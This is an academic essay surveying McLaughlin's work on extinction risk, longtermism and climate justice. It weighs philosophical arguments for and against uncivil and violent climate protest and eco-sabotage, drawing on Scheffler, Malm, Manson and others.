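McLaughlin's second account is also about people who are alive now, and it comes from Samuel Scheffler, whose work he had used in his thesis. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lifespans, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. We would be horrified, and a cancer researcher might well see little point in continuing the work. Part of the horror is that the people we love would die early. To remove that part, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which the human race has become infertile, so the last generation grows old and nobody need die early.

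Scheffler thinks that people in this world would still lose confidence in the value of many of their activities and stop seeing reasons to pursue them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture. This loss of confidence might extend even to pleasures like music and good food, which don't seem to depend on the future, though he is less sure about these. He admits all this is speculation. But if he is right, anyone who puts the human future in doubt also threatens our ability to find our own lives worthwhile, which would wrong us as well as future people.

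McLaughlin finds some promise in this, but he notes that we can partly test it by asking whether life has become empty for the many people who already believe that climate change threatens humanity. Young people report severe anxiety about the climate, and some say that humanity is doomed, but they are also angry, and most have not given up. They also have good reason to fear for themselves and their families, which Scheffler designed the infertility case to exclude, so their anxiety is weak evidence of how they would react to extinction alone.

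Avram Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "afterlife"*, makes a different objection. Scheffler argues that we care more about the existence of future people than about our own survival, because we would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, but not the fact that everyone now alive will die. Hiller replies that in the infertile world everyone now alive dies and nobody replaces them, and that the combination being catastrophic doesn't show which part is worse. This is a good objection to Scheffler's comparison, but McLaughlin needs only the claim that losing the human future would badly damage our lives, even if losing our own lives would be worse. Hiller also thinks that philosophers should ask social scientists how people value the future, which fits McLaughlin's view that the question is partly empirical.

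A bigger difficulty is that people in Scheffler's cases are certain that humanity is about to end, whereas climate change at most creates a risk of extinction. Scheffler himself says he knows that human life could end suddenly at any time, but that he normally takes it for granted that it will continue. Evidently, a background risk of extinction need not deprive our lives of value.

McLaughlin suggests that the effect may grow as warming gets worse. He also suggests it could be wrong to endanger people's ability to value their lives even if misinformation keeps most of them from noticing the danger. This second suggestion is convincing for some projects. A researcher whose cure will come too late to help anyone has lost something important, whether or not she knows it. The suggestion is less convincing for someone enjoying a meal, who loses nothing until she learns the truth.

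Scheffler's argument may apply better to communities than to the species. He observes that some people care about the survival of their nation or community almost as much as that of the people they love. A good example, from McLaughlin's thesis, is the Maldives, where people have specific and well-founded doubts about the future. We can understand those doubts without supposing that humanity is about to end. But the example involves the loss of a community, not existential risk in McLaughlin's minimal sense.

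He does not reject either account outright, but he finds a third connection, through the justification of protest, more promising.

### Longtermism as a political view

McLaughlin returned to longtermism in "Visionaries and Crackpots, Maniacs and Saints: Existential Risk and the Politics of Longtermism", published in the journal *Ratio* in 2025. This description relies only on the opening of the abstract on PhilPeople. He says that longtermists make strong claims about our collective priorities, yet political philosophers have paid them little attention. He explains that longtermism departs from established work on intergenerational justice in its new account of the value of the future and its concern about existential risks that might curtail that value. He then argues that this focus on existential risk is implausible. The opening of the abstract does not give his reasons, which may differ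 from his doubts in the *Monist* article.

Other critics have attacked the link between longtermism and the study of extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to counting a halt in technological progress as an existential catastrophe even if humanity went on to live sustainably and equitably for a billion years. They think few people would accept this, and that it is undemocratic to tie research on a danger everyone faces to the values of a small and powerful minority. They would separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethical question of whether and why that would be bad. McLaughlin's minimal definition of existential risk separates the two in much the same way.

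Longtermists have begun to answer political philosophers. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, agree with McLaughlin that longtermism and political philosophy have hardly engaged with each other. They defend institutional longtermism, the view that we should often give significant weight to institutions' expected long-term effects when we evaluate them. They think this is easier to defend than the same view about individuals. One person's donation may have only a tiny chance of affecting the far future, whereas a constitution can shape a country for centuries. It also seems too much to ask people to neglect their friends for the sake of the far future, but we already expect legislators to set their friendships aside.

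But what if the long-term good conflicts with justice? Schmidt and Barrett discuss an argument that they adapt from Hilary Greaves and MacAskill:

1. When the stakes are high enough, the value of the outcomes largely outweighs other considerations, such as justice.
2. The stakes are that high when institutions significantly affect the long-term future.
3. So in these cases, the value of the outcomes should largely decide which institutions we choose.

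The first step is somewhat intuitive, since we often let governments override ordinary constraints in a war or a natural disaster. The second depends on the expected number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill estimate this at about 10<sup>14</sup> if humanity stays on Earth, or about 10,000 for every person alive today.

Philosophers of climate justice are likely to resist the second step, because most of these people will never exist if humanity dies out. Justice concerns what we owe to particular people, and if nobody comes into existence, it is hard to say whom we have treated unjustly. Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge this difficulty and concede that intergenerational justice may therefore still conflict with the longtermist priority of avoiding extinction. McLaughlin reached a similar conclusion starting from intergenerational justice.

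They are more hopeful about practice. Pandemics, for instance, hurt the disadvantaged most, so preventing them serves justice as well as the long-term future. Natalie Jones (2023) likewise argues that policies against global catastrophic risk can and should produce more just outcomes. McLaughlin's Cambridge project was about cases where the two goals conflict, because a poor state can reduce the danger to everyone only by staying poor.

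Some longtermists think that governments shouldn't rely on longtermism. Carl Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, worry that the usual longtermist argument demands too much of citizens. If preventing the existence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens to reduce the risk by a minuscule amount, and voters would never accept this. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter.

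Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and the world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American therefore has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

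McLaughlin's *Monist* article does not mention AI. His closest remark on the subject is his 2020 comment to CSER about how political systems interact with "natural and emerging technological systems". In that comment, he did not name a particular technology or express a view about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what we intend.

Shulman and Thornley's argument resembles McLaughlin's account of the Just Target. In both cases, what we owe people for ordinary reasons is already enough to condemn the catastrophe. But a cost-benefit analysis compares total costs with total benefits, so it can support a policy without settling who should pay for it. If a rich state had created a danger that a poor state could remove more cheaply, the analysis might support having the poor state do the work, while a philosopher of climate justice would also want the rich state to pay for it.

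## What protest climate injustice permits

McLaughlin's third suggestion in the *Monist* article is about what people may do to resist a threat of extinction. How far someone may go in resisting a threat seems to depend partly on how bad the threat is. Climate activists already reason this way, often citing extinction to defend blockades or other lawbreaking. Including this argument in a theory of climate justice would mean taking activists' stated reasons seriously, and would not require choosing between Frick's and Scheffler's accounts of why extinction is bad.

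### Civil and uncivil disobedience

Liberal philosophers usually start from John Rawls's account of civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. Protesters act openly and accept punishment because they are appealing to their fellow citizens' sense of justice. As Manson (2024) explains in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, this account places civil disobedience between conscientious objection, which rests on private morality, and revolt, which rejects the government altogether.

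Rawls was writing about civil disobedience in a "nearly just" society. Its citizens have a duty to obey the law and a duty to oppose injustice, and sometimes they can't fully do both. Civil disobedience resolves this conflict, because someone who breaks the law openly and accepts the penalty still shows respect for other citizens. This argument for civility doesn't apply in a society that is far from just.

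McLaughlin thinks states with high emissions are unlikely to count as nearly just. So even Rawls, whom many philosophers consider especially restrictive, would probably not require climate protesters to be civil. Others, including Candice Delmas and Tommie Shelby, have defended uncivil disobedience, which may involve evading arrest or using limited violence, where serious injustice has damaged the bonds between citizens. McLaughlin says such injustice surely exists in the climate case too.

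However, he argues for this last step rather briefly. The usual examples involve people whose own state oppresses them, and who may therefore owe their fellow citizens less. A comfortable Londoner protesting about floods in Bangladesh may have no such grievance, so she would need a reason to disobey that doesn't depend on how her state treats her.

In a 2022 article for The Conversation, McLaughlin and Rob Jubb, his former thesis supervisor, gave an argument for breaking the law that they take from Delmas. If we should obey the law because doing so helps to prevent human misery, then preventing misery can also be a reason to disobey. Likewise, if the law has authority because it helps people to cooperate, it loses some of that authority when it fails to prevent warming that will destabilise the institutions that cooperation depends on. A protester in London can use this argument wherever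 the victims live. But it only weakens her reasons to obey, and she still has to show that her protest would do some good.

McLaughlin acknowledges that serious climate injustice could justify uncivil protest even if it isn't catastrophic. He therefore thinks we should ask which forms of uncivil protest the risk of catastrophe might permit, and in which contexts.

### Malm and the appeal to emergency

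Most climate groups have avoided violence, partly for strategic reasons. Extinction Rebellion relies on research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who argue that peaceful mass movements are more likely to succeed than violent ones. They argue that this is partly because peaceful movements recruit supporters more easily. The group emphasises their claim that such movements almost always succeed once 3.5% of the population takes part.

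The geographer Andreas Malm, in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), agrees that peacefulness has served the movement well. It makes joining easier and wins sympathy when the police use force, and he calls ever bigger mass actions "the main way forward". But he doubts that absolute nonviolence should be the only tactic forever, and asks what the movement should do if millions of people march and fossil fuel investment continues as before. Robeyns (2022), in *What to do about climate change (3)*, summarises his complaint that the crisis gets worse every year while the tactics stay the same.

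Malm also thinks that admirers of peaceful protest have misread its history, because peaceful movements often succeeded alongside more militant ones that made the peaceful movements' demands look reasonable. Martin Luther King, for instance, suggested that negotiating with him was the way to avoid a confrontation with more radical figures. This is an argument about strategy, and a review in the Sydney Review of Books notes that Malm does not try to persuade people who reject violence on moral grounds.

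His moral argument is that we must weigh property rights against a threat to everything we value, and that the weight of this threat "must tend towards the infinite". McLaughlin observes that radical environmentalists' rhetoric goes much further than their proposals. They talk about war but overwhelmingly rule out violence against people. One of Malm's central examples is temporarily disabling high-emitting SUVs and informing the owners, which is uncivil but far from an act of war.

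Even so, McLaughlin worries that invoking extinction can look like a "blank cheque". He compares it with the argument that climate change is so urgent that we must gamble on geoengineering. Stephen Gardiner has criticised that argument for bypassing the ordinary standards of justification, and militant protesters might be doing the same. McLaughlin is cautious about the comparison because opponents of climate policy often accuse protesters of exaggerating the danger to promote a radical programme. Protesters also haven't attempted anything on the scale of geoengineering.

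The infinite weight Malm gives extinction shows why the worry is serious. Any finite harm is negligible beside an infinite one, so the reasoning that permits damage to a pipeline would permit far worse things too. Malm rules those out, but he needs some other principle to do it. The problem remains even though extinction is unlikely, since a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss is still infinitely bad in expectation. We could avoid it by giving extinction a very large finite weight and multiplying that by the amount a protest reduces the risk. But a single protest reduces the risk by very little, if at all, so the appeal to extinction would then justify much less than it first seemed to.

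McLaughlin's other worry is that militancy may undercut mass movements. Darrel Moellendorf argues that mass mobilisation is the best way to counter the power of money in politics, and mass movements usually need moderate tactics to attract wide support. McLaughlin notes that moderate activists talk about extinction too, so the danger would come from the militants' tactics rather than their language. He also asks whether militant protest would weaken a moderate movement, and whether a moderate movement could succeed on its own.

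Answering a similar objection from the journalist George Monbiot, Malm says in *In Defense of Sabotage* (2023) that militants should not target the people whose support the movement needs, and that property destruction should be one tactic among many. But people who lose nothing may still disapprove of sabotage. Manson cites research by Benjamin Farrer and Graig Klein suggesting that the public views environmental sabotage more favourably when green parties fail to make political gains and less favourably when they succeed. If so, the effect of militancy depends on whether people think peaceful politics is working. McLaughlin does not resolve either of his worries.

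### Can self-defence justify violent protest?

Just war theory sets conditions on when people may use force, so it might limit the kinds of protest that climate injustice can justify. Malm has suggested that it could help us think about the climate crisis. In *Not just war*, McLaughlin and Jubb (2026) argue that the theory's dominant contemporary form cannot justify violent climate protest. This account relies on the abstract of that article and an earlier conference abstract.

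They mean the form called reductivism, which holds that all justified violence, even in war, must rest on individuals' rights to defend themselves and others. On the traditional view, soldiers on both sides may fight because they are soldiers. Reductivists ask instead whether each person has done something that makes them liable to defensive force, meaning that such force would not wrong them. A soldier who takes part in an unjust invasion may be liable, while one who resists it is not.

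Their argument has three stages:

1. Malm's attack on strategic pacifism raises a real question about violence, and reductivism is the dominant philosophical approach to such questions.
2. Reductivists will struggle to show that individuals are liable for climate harms serious enough to justify defensive force.
3. Violent protest is unlikely to be necessary to protect individuals, because it will not effectively reduce their vulnerability to climate change.

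Invented figures illustrate the second and third stages. Suppose a coal plant will run for forty years and raise the risk of early death for each of eight billion people by one in ten million. That amounts to 800 expected deaths, but the risk to any one person is far too small to justify force in self-defence. If protesters closed the plant for a month, and no other plant replaced its output, each person's risk would fall by only about one in five billion.

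In the conference abstract, Jubb and McLaughlin add that climate change results from the way social and political practices combine emissions, rather than from individually harmful emissions. Reductivists can hold people liable only for harm they cause themselves or as part of a structured collective. Millions of drivers are not a structured collective, but an oil company arguably is, so the argument about liability seems stronger against targeting drivers than against targeting the company.

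A reductivist could also reply that protesters defend everyone at once. Across eight billion people, closing the plant for a month would prevent between one and two expected deaths, and most of us would accept substantial property damage to save one life. This reply works only if we may add up tiny risks to different people. McLaughlin and Jubb do not address it in their abstracts.

In the conference abstract, Jubb and McLaughlin also object that, if climate policy is clearly unjust, reductivism seems to treat the police who enforce it as wrongful aggressors. An officer who arrests a climate protester would then be liable to serious and perhaps lethal force, which they find implausible, as would most people. The 2026 abstract does not mention this objection.

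Their conclusion leaves open whether violent protest could ever be justified. It may instead count against reductivism. They say that reductivism, as an individualistic theory, cannot reach plausible conclusions about resistance to a collective threat like climate change. Someone who thinks that limited damage to property is sometimes permissible could accept all three stages and look for a different justification.

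### Manson's defence of eco-sabotage

We may destroy an attacker's weapon to protect the victim, and Manson argues that some eco-sabotage, meaning sabotage to protect animals or the environment, is literally defence of this kind. It must meet five conditions taken from just war theory: a just cause, a reasonable chance of success, proportionality, necessity and discrimination. Discrimination, which in war means distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, here means that saboteurs may target property but never people. Manson says that if nobody could defend this distinction between property and people, all eco-sabotage should be impermissible.

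McLaughlin takes seriously the objection that saboteurs force their private moral views on a democratic society. He answers that they may act only on values that nobody may reject, such as basic human rights, which a majority vote cannot override. On this view, the strongest case for sabotage rests on protecting people from climate change. An appeal to animals' equal right to life would be weaker, because many citizens reasonably disagree about that right.

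Manson applies his conditions to the case of Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States and claimed responsibility in 2017. They caused about $6 million of damage, less than 0.17% of the pipeline's budget, and delayed it by around two months. They were sentenced to eight and six years in prison. They had already tried public hearings, petitions, boycotts and civil disobedience, so Manson finds it plausible that they acted as a last resort. But he does not think the case is straightforward, and he says less destructive action is always preferable.

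The difficulty is the chance of success, because a two-month delay does not stop climate change and some of the delayed oil may flow later. Manson replies that a single act need not succeed alone if it is part of a promising long-term strategy. His example is the Valve Turners, five activists who interrupted the flow of oil from Canada in 2016 and planned to argue in court that they had prevented a greater harm. The Minnesota courts allowed this defence, but the judge acquitted the defendants before they could present it.

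Manson disagrees most clearly with McLaughlin and Jubb about how to judge whether violence protects people. McLaughlin and Jubb ask whether it would make individuals safer, and conclude that it probably wouldn't. Manson also counts an act's contribution to a larger campaign. But if the campaign works by changing the law or public opinion, the act protects people only through politics, and it looks less like seizing an attacker's weapon. Manson accepts that an act can be both defence and political action, but the comparison with self-defence does less to justify an act the more its success depends on politics.

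They also differ about what makes the emissions wrongful. Manson suggests that a pipeline's emissions might be impermissible because they exceed some population's fair share, or because we can show that they harm particular people. He admits that both arguments are controversial. McLaughlin's defence of equal shares would support the first, but exceeding a fair share normally makes someone liable to pay compensation, and a further argument is needed to show that it makes their property a legitimate target.

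The objection about the police has less force against Manson, because he forbids attacks on people and requires a public justification in addition to one based on individual defensive rights. Whether resistance must have a reasonable chance of success is still disputed, as the title of Lai and Flanigan's *Justifying Futile Climate Resistance* (2026) indicates. Malm rejects any demand for certainty, pointing out that the enslaved people who rebelled in Haiti in 1791 could not have known they would win.

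### Victims who cannot answer back

Resistance can matter to the people who resist, whether or not it succeeds. In *Climate Resistance and the Far Future*, McLaughlin (2023) argues that many future victims of climate change will lose this benefit. Much of the harm from today's emissions will come long after the emitters have died, and he says this delay threatens people's access to "resistance goods", which depend on addressing others, often through political opposition. The abstract lists three of these goods (self-assertion, solidarity and testimony) but doesn't define them, so the definitions below are a reconstruction.

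Self-assertion is standing up to those who wrong you and insisting that you count. Solidarity is having others recognise the wrong and take your side against it. Testimony is telling people what they have done to you, in a way that calls for a response. Suppose a woman loses her home to the sea in 2150 because of emissions from the 2020s. She can condemn the people responsible, but they are dead and will never have to face her. Her neighbours can support her, but she cannot join the people who opposed those emissions at the time. She can describe what happened, but not to those who most needed to hear it. McLaughlin says that many future people will therefore experience climate injustice as demeaning, isolating and silencing, which adds to the injustice of the physical harm.

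In his thesis, McLaughlin argued that noncompliance disrespects people who are alive now and can see how little they count. Here, the victims suffer a further wrong because they are born too late to reply.

The strength of the argument depends on whom the victims need to address. States and companies can outlive their members, and people today demand apologies and reparations from governments for slavery and colonial rule. The woman in 2150 might do the same if the state that produced the emissions still exists. She could then confront the state, but not the people who made the decisions, and it would be too late to stop them. Protesters in the 2020s can still stop them, although they can only guess what she would want to say.
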